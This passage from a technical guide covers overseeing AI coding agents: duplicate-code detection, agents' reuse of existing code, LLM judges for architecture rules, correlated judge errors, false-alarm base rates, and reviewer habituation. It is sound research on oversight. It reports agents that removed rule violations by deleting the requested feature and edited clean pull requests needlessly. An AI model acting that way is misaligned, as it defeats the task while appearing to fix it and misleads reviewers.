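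Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 of the pairs that have little text in common. They estimate that in 93.9% of such pairs the two methods do not have the same main function (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). A detector that correctly rejects these pairs therefore scores worse on the benchmark. The benchmark also contains so few non-clones that a program which labels every pair a clone has a precision of 96.9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 98.4%. The researchers estimate that this could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers that used the dataset. Their criticism does not apply to using the benchmark for clone types 1 to 3.

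Current embedding models separate clones from non-clones almost perfectly on six other datasets, but these consist mostly of solutions to programming contests and exercises. Solutions to different problems are probably easy to tell apart, whereas a real project may contain closely related functions such as `parseDay` and `formatDay`. Datasets drawn from real projects are small. SeSaMe, for example, has 857 pairs of Java methods that people rated for similarity.

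Model rankings also change from one codebase to another. In *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025), a model that did well on a company's own code ranked only seventh on a dataset from BigCloneBench. A team choosing a detector could collect twenty duplicates it already knows about and count how many each detector finds.

### Whether clones do harm

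Juergens and colleagues asked the developers of five systems about 724 groups of code clones whose copies no longer matched. In 203 groups the differences were accidental, and 107 of those groups contained a fault. In one faulty group, a developer had added a check for missing data to one copy of a function but not to the other, which could still crash. Seventeen of the faults could crash the system or lose data, and another 44 caused unexpected behaviour visible to users.

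This is strong evidence that forgotten copies cause faults, but it does not show that cloned code is worse than other code. The researchers had no fault counts for the rest of these systems, so they compared the fault rate in the differing lines with a textbook range of 0.1 to 50 faults per thousand lines. The differing lines averaged 48.1, near the top of that range.

Later studies found less harm from clones. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) cites one study in which most bugs had no significant association with clones, and another in which only 1% to 4% of inconsistent changes introduced a fault. In the paper's own study of three Java systems at one company, 17% of type 3 clones contained documented faults, and developers had fixed half of these faults in every copy.

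Kapser and Godfrey argue that cloning is often good engineering. Linux developers, for instance, copied a driver for one disk controller to support Atari hardware, then copied the result for a Sun computer. Changing the original would have meant retesting it on old devices. In a random sample of clones from the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet, Kapser and Godfrey judged that as many as 71% had a positive effect on maintainability. They based this figure on their own opinion of each clone and did not count faults or measure the effort of later changes.

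The two positions are compatible because Juergens and colleagues studied copies that had drifted apart, while Kapser and Godfrey also counted copies that were meant to diverge. Whether copies cause problems seems to depend on whether they have to stay the same and whether developers know about them. In the one Cobol system that Juergens and colleagues examined, only 10% of the differences were accidental, compared with about 30% or more in each of the other four systems. The Cobol system's maintainers routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything. The researchers also counted unclear cases as deliberate, which may explain part of the gap.

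Almost all of this evidence concerns clones that a text or token matcher can find. The same kind of fault can arise in type 4 clones, where developers are less likely to find the other copy, but these studies do not measure how often that happens.

### Which duplicates to flag

In a later paper, *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (2021), Godfrey and Kapser recommend judging each clone by the developer's intent, the likely risk and what the team has done to reduce it. When an agent's change adds a clone, the most useful question is whether a future change to one copy would also have to be made in the other. Kapser and Godfrey suggest looking at what the code depends on. Copies that handle something internal to the system, such as parsing its data, usually have the same requirements and have to change together.

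| Duplicate in the catalogue | Must the copies change together? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A second filter that hides withdrawn products | Yes, or customers will see products that are not for sale | Block the change |
| A second price formatter | Yes, when the company changes how it rounds | Flag it |
| A separate importer for each supplier's files | No, each supplier changes its format independently | Accept it, with a comment naming the original |
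| The same permission check at the start of every controller | Yes, but each controller needs its own call | Accept it, and check automatically that none is missing |

The comment in the third row takes little effort to write and makes a later search much easier. The Linux developers left the same kind of comment when they copied drivers, so anyone can follow the chain of copies.

Duplicate code written by an agent deserves more suspicion than code a developer copied and pasted, because the developer knew the original existed. If the agent's explanation of its change doesn't mention the older function, nobody has decided whether to reuse it.

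### Whether agents duplicate more than people

Two studies appear to contradict each other. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) found more redundancy in agents' pull requests than in people's. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found about twice as much duplication in files written by people as in AI-generated files.

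Huang and colleagues examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They embedded every function that existed before each change and every new one, leaving out functions that the author had only moved or renamed. The score of a pull request is the highest similarity between any new function f and any existing function g:

score = max over f, g of cos(v(f), v(g))

where v(f) is the vector for f. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

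A similarity of 0.287 does not mean that 28.7% of the code is redundant, and nobody checked whether the matching functions were clones. The score also rises with the number of new functions, because each one is another chance of a close match. The paper does not report how pull requests that add no functions were scored. If they scored zero, part of the difference could arise because agents add functions more often.

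Mao and colleagues identified AI-written code through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared it with code of similar size from the same projects, written before the first sign of AI use. Using jscpd, a tool that matches text and tokens, they found that 27.57% of lines in the human-written files were duplicates, compared with 14.29% in the AI-written files. Nearly all of the difference came from duplication between files (26.62% against 13.22%). However, the AI-written files had slightly more separate clones per file (0.504 against 0.448).

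Both results could be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose a developer copies a 200-line controller and changes a few names, while an agent writes its own 15-line version of an existing price formatter. A line count would include most of the developer's 200 lines and none of the agent's 15, because the agent's text is new. Huang and colleagues' score ignores length, so the agent's function could score as high as the developer's controller. People who copy and paste produce clones of types 1 to 3, while a model that writes from scratch is more likely to produce type 4, which jscpd cannot find.

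The samples differ too. Huang and colleagues studied pull requests that agents had submitted to a single project. Mao and colleagues studied thousands of files, but only those whose authors had chosen to mention AI, and much of the code came from chat assistants whose output a person had selected and edited. They also had up to two human-written files for each AI-written one and worried that this gave the human files more chances to match each other, but the result held when they kept only one human file per AI file. Their concern suggests that the tool compared the sampled files only with each other, in which case it would miss an AI-written file that repeats code from elsewhere in the project.

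Neither study shows how many of an agent's new functions repeat something the project already had, which is what an overseer would want to know. For now, a low score from a text-based duplicate checker is poor evidence that an agent has reused existing code.

### Testing whether agents reuse what exists

A newer benchmark, RepoReuse, tests this more directly. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 75 series of five tasks each on five Python libraries. The agent's code from one task stays in the project for the next. Each task has a reference solution that calls certain existing functions, and the benchmark checks whether the agent's code calls them too. The instructions never name the library's own functions, but from the second task on, they list the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourage it to reuse them.

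The researchers tested four models, each with two agent programs. The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, failed to use 24.3% of the relevant library functions and 13.6% of the functions it had written earlier. Qwen3.7-plus failed to use about half of the library functions and a third of its own.

They also counted how often agents rewrote a function instead of calling it. They counted new code as a duplicate if it called at least 80% of the functions that an existing function calls, but not the existing function itself. After the first task, 13.8% of the series contained at least one duplicate, and after the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The 50.8% is a share of series, so it does not mean that half of the code was redundant. The count can only rise, because a series stays counted once it has had a duplicate.

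Agents often missed reusable functions because they didn't look for them. The share of relevant library functions whose code they opened fell from 83.6% in the first task to 35.4% in the fifth. They also left many of their own earlier functions unused, despite opening almost all of them, much as agents in some sessions of Helwig's project ignored design documents already in the context. In one series of tasks on seaborn, a plotting library, DeepSeek's model wrote a function that centres numbers within groups, and the next task needed the same calculation. The agent read its earlier function but rewrote the logic. Its file passed all ten tests but was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

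A further experiment with Qwen3.7-plus suggests a simple remedy, which is to give the agent a list of the functions it has already written. With no information about its earlier work, the agent reused 30.0% of its own functions. A list of their names, inputs and behaviour raised this to 67.8%, but reuse was only 29.2% when the agent was given their complete source code. Some of the gain may have come from a sentence encouraging reuse, which accompanied the list but not the source code. The agent also explored the library less when it had the list, and reused fewer of the library's functions (50.5%, compared with 58.9% without the list). A team that tries this should therefore list the project's shared functions as well as recent ones.

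Ma and colleagues did not test human developers, so these figures do not show that agents are worse than people. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and a good programmer might sometimes have good reason not to call the same functions.

### Checking a single change

Suppose the catalogue's agent has added a feature that shows when a product will be back in stock. The suppliers send dates as text, such as "05/03/2026" for 5 March. The feature works and its tests pass.

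**List the new functions.** On a branch with the agent's changes, this command prints most of them:

```
git diff main...HEAD | grep '^+.*function '
```

It misses functions written in other styles, so a tool that reads the syntax tree is more reliable. The reviewer can skip functions that the agent only moved or renamed, and begin with those that parse, format, validate or calculate something, since the project is most likely to have these already. Here the list includes one from `stock/restock.ts`:

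```
function readSupplierDate(text: string): Date {
    const [day, month, year] = text.split("/").map(Number);
    return new Date(year, month - 1, day);
}
```

**Search by signature.** A function's signature is its name, the inputs it takes and the type of result it returns. The older function may have any name, so it is better to search for the types. This one takes text and returns a `Date`:

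```
grep -rn '): Date' --include='*.ts' .
```

Among the results is a function in `shared/dates.ts`:

```
export function parseDay(input: string): Date | null {
    const parts = /^(\d{1,2})\/(\d{1,2})\/(\d{4})$/.exec(input.trim());
    if (!parts) return null;
    const [, day, month, year] = parts.map(Number);
    const date = new Date(year, month - 1, day);
    return date.getMonth() === month - 1 ? date : null;
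}
```

The search by type would miss the older function if it returned the date as a number, so the reviewer can also search by meaning. They can look for code that uses the same building blocks, here `new Date(`, or use an embedding tool to find the ten functions most similar to the new one. They can also ask a separate agent session where the project turns text into dates, without showing it the new function.

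The reviewer compares how the two functions behave by running both on ordinary inputs and on awkward ones. HyClone discards inputs that cause errors, but the reviewer should keep them because parsers often differ in how they handle bad data.

| Input | `parseDay` (existing) | `readSupplierDate` (new) |
|---|---|---|
| "05/03/2026" | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| " 5/3/2026 " | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
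| "31/02/2026" | null | 3 March 2026 |
| "05/03/26" | null | 5 March 1926 |
| "soon" | null | An invalid date |

The functions agree on valid dates and differ on invalid ones. The new function turns an impossible date into a plausible one, so the shop could promise customers delivery on a day no supplier mentioned. A threshold of 80% matching outputs might have hidden this if most test inputs had been valid.

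**Decide.** In this case, the agent should delete its function and reuse `parseDay`. The layering rules have to allow `stock/` to import from `shared/`, and the calling code has to handle `null`:

```
const date = parseDay(row.restockDate);
if (date === null) {
    reportBadRow(row);
}
```

If the suppliers had been sending two-digit years, it would have been better to merge the functions by changing `parseDay` to accept them. Other parts of the program may rely on `parseDay` rejecting such dates, so the reviewer would first have needed to check all the code that calls it.

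Accepting the duplicate would make sense if one supplier wrote the month first. "05/03/2026" would then mean 3 May, and that supplier's format could change without affecting anyone else's. The duplicate's name should include the supplier's, and a comment should point to `parseDay`, so that the next person or agent to search for a date parser finds both and can see why there are two.

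## Judging design rules that need interpretation

Visual Studio Code's rule against using another component's storage keys is one that no import checker can decide. Suppose the catalogue application has the same rule. Its stock component saves the level at which a product counts as nearly sold out, under the key `stock.lowLevel`. An agent asked to add an "only a few left" badge to the catalogue page writes this:

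```
// file: web/product_badge.ts
import { settings } from "../shared/settings";

const colour = settings.get("badge.colour");     // the badge's own key
const limit  = settings.get("stock.lowLevel");   // the stock component's key
```

Both calls use the same import and function, which every component is allowed to use. Only the text in quotation marks differs. If the stock component's developers later rename the key, or start counting boxes instead of single items, the badge will be wrong.

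If every key starts with its owner's name, a text search will find most violations, so a team that can adopt this convention should do that first. But the search can miss keys that code builds from several pieces of text, and old keys may have no prefix. The wording of the rule can also be unclear. Visual Studio Code's version, which Sharma reproduces, forbids using another component's keys "only to make changes to that component". The badge reads the key without changing anything, so it may or may not break that rule. Someone has to interpret the rule, and a team can use an LLM judge for this.

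### What to give the judge

A judge that sees only the rule and the diff has to guess who owns the key. A fuller request might look like this:

```
Rule:       A component must not read or write another
            component's storage keys.
Reason:     The owner may rename a key or change its meaning.
Applies if: the change adds or edits code that uses stored settings.
Allowed:    a component's own keys; functions the owner provides.
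Change:     [the diff and the full text of the edited files]
Elsewhere:  [every other place where the same keys appear]
Verdict:    satisfied, violated, does not apply, or cannot tell
Evidence:   the file and line that use the key, and the file
            and line that show who owns it
```

The reason for a rule helps decide cases that its wording leaves open. A badge that reads the key depends on the key's name and meaning as much as one that writes it, so it breaks a rule meant to prevent that dependence. Reading would be harmless if the team were only worried about components overwriting each other's settings.

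Without a "does not apply" verdict, the judge would have to say that a stylesheet change either satisfies or violates a rule that has nothing to do with stylesheets, and both answers would distort the results. SWE-Shield's verifier has a "neutral" label for this purpose. "Cannot tell" means instead that the rule may apply but the judge lacks the information to decide.

An exact search for each key should supply the code from elsewhere. Here the search finds the line in `stock/settings.ts` that declares `stock.lowLevel`, and beside it a function, `isLowStock()`, that the badge could have used. With the two lines of evidence, a reviewer can check the verdict in a minute, and a program can reject any verdict that cites a nonexistent line.

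Breaking the decision into smaller questions may help. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) uses a judge that must base its verdict on evidence. The judge is given human-written guidance for each rule and a short, fixed list of questions. For the storage rule, the questions could be which keys the change uses, which component declares each key, and whether the new code belongs to that component.

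### Testing models on architecture decisions

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can tell whether code follows a written decision. The researchers collected 980 architecture decision records from 109 large GitHub repositories. Because some records contained several decisions, they ended up with 1,317 that they counted as accepted. These included decisions marked "Proposed" or "WIP" (work in progress), so some may never have been in force.

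Many repositories were too large for the models to read, so the researchers converted the code into embeddings and retrieved the five snippets closest to each decision. The model Marco-o1 read the decision and the snippets, then chose one of three labels: compliant, not compliant, or code insufficient to answer. Three more models read the same material and Marco-o1's answer, then gave their own labels.

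The four models agreed fairly consistently on the labels, with a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.724. The three validators had already seen Marco-o1's answer and may have tended to repeat it, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgments.

The researchers also checked 305 decisions by hand. Their published percentages imply that 65 were not compliant, 179 were compliant, and 61 were impossible to judge from the code. The number of violations each model caught, and the number of false alarms, follow from the same percentages:

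| Model | Parameters | Correct labels | Violations caught, of 65 | False alarms, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 7.6 billion | 91.1% | 57 (88%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 billion | 90.4% | 60 (92%) | 10 (4.2%) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.2 billion | 85.2% | 50 (77%) | 17 (7.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82.9% | 55 (85%) | 8 (3.3%) |

Marco-o1 has the best overall score, but in 20 of its 27 errors it labeled a decision compliant when the decision was violated or impossible to judge. An overseer is unlikely to notice such errors.

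These are good results for small models, but they don't show how well the models would find violations in a whole repository. The models had to answer "not compliant" if no snippet showed any trace of the decision, and the human experts worked from the same material. Suppose a record requires the application to log every price change. If the code does this in a file that the search didn't retrieve, "not compliant" is the correct answer under the instructions, even though the project follows the decision. The models could also miss a real violation. If 39 of the catalogue's controllers follow a rule and one breaks it, five snippets will probably show only controllers that follow it.

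At least one model was wrong in 92 of the 305 cases. Of these, 39 (42%) concerned infrastructure and deployment, 24 (26%) broad principles, and 16 (17%) the way modules interact. Su and colleagues don't report how many of the 305 decisions were about deployment, so the error rate for those decisions can't be calculated. They attribute 45% of the errors to misreading the decision's wording or logic, for example by treating partial compliance as full compliance. Another 28% came from missing context.

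### Missing context and rules about deployment

Larger models would probably misread fewer decisions, but they can't judge a file they haven't seen. The exact search for keys helps because it starts from the change. Letting the judge search the repository itself would also help, as long as it reports what it searched for.

Some rules depend on facts outside the source code. For example, network settings determine whether customers' browsers can reach the stock service directly. A judge that has only the code should answer "cannot tell", but models often fail to do so. Marco-o1 chose the equivalent label in only 42 of the 61 cases where that label was correct.

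A team can also give the judge configuration files, or it can check the running system instead. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes Archer, a tool that compares the architecture a user has written with facts recovered from a running Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run a company's programs using the Kubernetes software). Archer reports mismatches without a model having to infer the deployment from code.

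### Tests with stronger models

There is little evidence on stronger models. In November 2026, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* still described using language models for conformance checking as little studied.

*Fixed or Deleted?* includes newer models but gives them a harder task. Agents reviewed pull requests and repaired any problems without a list of the rules. In 45 runs where the pull request broke an architecture rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 19 and the larger Claude Fable 5.1 repaired 13. Sonnet removed the violation in 36 runs and Fable in 37, but often by deleting the new feature. Both models also edited or deleted code in all 25 of their runs on pull requests that contained no defect, so an edit didn't show that the agent had recognised a violation. The instruction to fix problems may have encouraged these unnecessary edits, and the results don't show how well the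 same models would judge a rule they had been given.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tests judges on stated rules, though the rules are for chat answers, not code. The researchers had models write some answers that followed a rule and others that broke it. One judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, caught 98.1% of the violations but also rejected 15.1% of the answers that complied.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

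One common remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take a majority vote. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges are wrong about the same items. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted answers. They then estimated how many independent judges a group was worth:

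effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.206, so they were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items, more than half of each judge's errors. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

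Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that having the same developer made almost no difference among frontier models. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were wrong too often for this to help much. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, below the three best models.

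These figures come from judging responses, so the correlations for architecture rules may differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of judge shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to reveal it.

Architecture judges can also fail together because they see the same evidence. If they all receive the same five snippets, they will all miss a relevant file that the snippets leave out. Giving them different evidence may help more than adding another model. For the storage rule, one judge could work from the diff and the search results while another explores the repository, and a plain text search could be a third check.

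### Why most alarms can be false

A judge's alarms can be mostly wrong even when the judge is usually right. Let b be the share of changes that violate the rule, s the share of violations the judge catches, and f the share of sound changes it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, close to Qwen3-14B's result. The table below shows this judge's results on 100,000 changes at two published violation rates. Ghimire and Damian found that 0.29% of agent-assisted commits broke a written import rule, and Yu and colleagues found violations in 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches on the larger issues in SWE-Shield.

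| | 0.29% violate the rule | 37% violate the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that violate it | 290 | 37,000 |
| Violations caught | 261 | 33,300 |
| Sound changes | 99,710 | 63,000 |
| Sound changes wrongly flagged | 4,986 | 3,150 |
| Alarms that are right | 5% | 91% |

In the first column, catching every violation would raise the share of correct alarms only from 5.0% to 5.5%. To make half the alarms correct, the team would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.26%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance.

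Checking more rules also produces more false alarms. If a judge checks each change against 20 rules and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes on each rule, about 64% of sound changes will raise at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

An ordinary program can improve these odds by filtering the changes before the judge examines them. Suppose only 2% of changes touch stored settings, and these include all the violations. The judge would then examine 2,000 of the 100,000 changes, catch the same 261 violations and raise only about 86 false alarms, so 75% of its alarms would be correct. The filter must include changes that read a key in unusual ways, because the judge won't examine anything the filter leaves out.

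Without a filter, a judge whose alarms are right 5% of the time should not block changes, but it can still save a reviewer work. The reviewer would read about 20 flagged changes to find one violation, compared with about 345 changes picked at random. ContextCov also uses its judge only for warnings.

### Why published violation rates differ so much

The 0.29% and 37% figures are compatible because the two studies counted different things. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) report an even higher rate, 43.1%. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks and gave agents 500 tasks. The rules cover much more than architecture. SymPy, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. About half the violations, such as running tests the wrong way, occurred while the agent was working and would not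 appear in the final patch.

| Study | What counts as a violation | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghimire and Damian | A new import that breaks a written rule | Agent-assisted commits to code the rule covers | 0.29% |
| Su and colleagues | Code that contradicts a decision, or no trace of it in five snippets | Decisions checked by hand | 21% |
| He and colleagues | A failed test of a reviewer's requirement | Repairs that pass the functional tests | 34% |
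| Yu and colleagues | Breaking any of the constraints linked to an issue | Issues selected because they had relevant constraints | 37% |
| Dang and colleagues | Breaking a contribution policy, in the patch or while working | Policies that applied to the task | 43% |

The figure in the first row is low partly because it covers one kind of rule, and most of the commits are ordinary ones that give little opportunity to break that rule. By contrast, SWE-Shield's issues average 3.6 relevant constraints each, and He and colleagues chose requirements that are easy to break.

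None of these is the right base rate for a particular team. The storage rule is closest to the first row, because the judge would check ordinary changes for one specific fault. But developers may break it more often than an import rule, since no linter warns them.

### Planting violations to test a judge

To measure s and f, a team needs changes whose correct verdicts it already knows. Past code reviews are an unreliable source of these verdicts because reviewers miss things. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) reports that when the same 50 pull requests went through several independent rounds of curation, each round found real issues that the previous one had missed. If a judge flags an issue missing from the answer key, the key may therefore be wrong.

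A team can instead plant violations and mix them with clean controls, which are similar changes without a violation. *Fixed or Deleted?* used 30 pull requests that each added a small, plausible feature to one of ten open-source projects. It planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left five clean. The scoring rule for each defect existed before the pull request, and the study confirmed that the rule detected the defect in the changed code but not in the original.

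For the storage rule, a team could start with these cases:

| Test change | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The badge reads `stock.lowLevel` directly | Violated |
| The badge joins "stock." and "lowLevel" to build the key | Violated |
| The badge calls `isLowStock()` | Satisfied |
| The stock component reads its own key | Satisfied |
| A stylesheet changes the badge's colour | Does not apply |

The first and third cases add the same feature, so a judge that flags every change involving stock levels will get one of them wrong. Dang and colleagues tested each of their automatic checks similarly, with one case that satisfied the policy, one that violated it and one it didn't apply to.

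A small test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If a judge catches 27 of 30 planted violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. If it raises no false alarms on five clean changes, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.26% would take about 1,150 clean changes with no false alarms. Recently merged changes are easy to collect as controls, but a person should check every alarm on them because some may contain real violations. Five runs of the judge on one change are not five independent tests, so *Fixed or Deleted?* treats the pull request as the unit in its statistics.

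The team should not use the share of correct alarms in the test as a forecast, because 25 of the 30 test changes are violations. With that mix, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean changes would be right in 99% of its alarms. To get a forecast, the team has to put s and f into the formula above with a realistic value of b.

It can also work backwards from the share of changes the judge flags, a, to estimate how many really violate the rule. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this correction for accuracy scores. For violations it becomes

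b = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the first column of the base-rate table, the judge flags 5.247% of changes, so the formula gives an estimated violation rate of (5.247 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 0.29%. If the true false-alarm rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 0.87%, three times as high. A team can't use a judge to measure the rate of rare violations accurately unless it knows the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely.

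Planted violations also tend to be more clear-cut than real ones, and they test only what the team thought to plant. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns that a review system can lose its other findings while still catching the planted defect, and that the score would not show the loss. The judge's error rates may also depend on which agent wrote the code. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a judge calibrated on one model's output has the same error rates on another's. A team that switches to a new coding agent should have that agent write some of the test changes and measure the judge's error rates again.

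## Reviewing the change and the agent's record of making it

The results of dependency checks, duplicate searches and LLM judges usually go to a person reviewing a pull request. The reviewer works mainly from the diff, which leaves out most of the system.

A forbidden import appears in full in the diff, although it looks like any other import. The diff shows only the new copy of a duplicated function, because the original is in a file the agent never touched. If a new controller should have called the permission check and didn't, nothing in the diff shows the omission. Reviewers also tend to write their comments beside changed lines, and a missing call has no line to comment on.

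The reviewer has to remember or search the rest of the system to notice what is missing. One OpenStack reviewer wrote that some new code was "duplicated in the other module", which no one could see without knowing that module.

### How often reviewers raise design problems

That comment comes from *Symptoms of Architecture Erosion in Code Reviews* (2022), which studied Nova and Neutron, two large parts of the OpenStack cloud software, from 2014 to 2018. Li, Soliman and colleagues read 20,211 review comments containing words such as "layer", "violation" or "redundant", and 1,063 chosen at random from the other 289,100. Of all the comments they read, 502 (2.4%) raised a design problem.

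The true share is probably lower, because most of the comments in the sample came from the keyword search. Only 7 of the 1,063 random comments raised a design problem. At that rate, about 2,400 of the two projects' 309,000 review comments would raise one, or 0.8%. Seven is a small number to extrapolate from, so anything from 0.4% to 1.4% is plausible.

Developers usually addressed the problems reviewers raised. In 361 discussions about changes that the projects later merged, developers fixed the problem in 312 and left it in the code in 49. The paper's figure of 89.6% addressed is higher because it also counts 111 abandoned changes, most of which had failed automated tests. None of these figures measure how many design problems reviewers missed.

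The evidence on agents' code is less direct. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests by theme. About 14% concerned restructuring, simplification or redundancy, and 3.3% concerned dependencies, modules and imports. The scheme has no category for architecture. Many of the comments may also have come from AI agents rather than people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrote 72% of review comments in the same collection of pull requests.

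People and AI reviewers also comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement to the code or reported a defect. Human reviewers more often asked why the author had done something. Such questions made up 31% of their comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. The lower figure is worrying because these questions are one of the few ways a reviewer can discover that an author didn't know about a rule. But coding agents appeared late in the study period, so other changes in how people review may explain part of the difference.

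Developers report paying more attention to design. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. These are developers' opinions of their own reviews and don't show whether reviewers catch more design problems than before.

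### What volume does to attention

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% and some human participation in only 16%. But when they compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories, human participation was almost identical, at 30.1% and 30.8%. Little human review seems to be normal in these projects, whoever wrote the code. The counts miss anyone who read a change and approved it without a comment.

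Whether a pull request gets reviewed may depend more on how many its contributor submits than on whether they used AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI research projects and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had declined. Pull requests with signs of AI use typically had a review rate about eight percentage points below the rest, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests had a much lower review rate, sometimes below 30%, compared with about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use.

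Individual reviewers also become more lenient as they review more agent pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so these reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

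The paper favours habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same 400 people, found no decline in how specific or actionable those comments were.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which a change's size, spread across files and presentation also influenced how many defects reviewers found. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39.9% of a sample of pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of people's. Many combined a feature or fix with its tests, which is good practice. But a feature combined with an unrelated restructuring is harder to review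 because the reviewer has to work out which moved lines belong to which purpose.

### Why polite reviews are weak evidence

Huang and colleagues, who scored agents' pull requests as more redundant than people's, also measured the tone of the reviews. They used a program to label each human comment on 3,858 pull requests as neutral or as one of six emotions. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so redundancy accumulates unnoticed.

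That may be true, but the study doesn't test it. The redundancy scores come from one project and the emotion data from many, and the researchers did not check whether reviewers missed particular duplicates. The neutral tone could also have a simpler explanation. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. An emotion classifier would probably label most of these instructions neutral. People may also have less reason to get angry with a program.

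A better test would take pull requests that contain a confirmed duplicate and count how many reviewers mention it.

### Architectural decisions that nobody reviews

When an agent builds something new, a reviewer may not realise that the diff contains an architectural decision. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that agents choose frameworks, databases and ways of connecting services within seconds and leave no record of why. Some of these choices come from the agent's defaults or a project template, and others from how the agent divides the work, since giving each sub-agent its own files also sets the boundaries between modules.

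Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first was for a chatbot that answered questions from a list, and Claude Code wrote 141 lines in two files. The second was for one that gave answers in a fixed, validated format, which took 472 lines in four files, including code to retry after a bad answer. The third was for one with three tools, such as looking up a customer's account, and Claude Code produced 827 lines in six files and a database.

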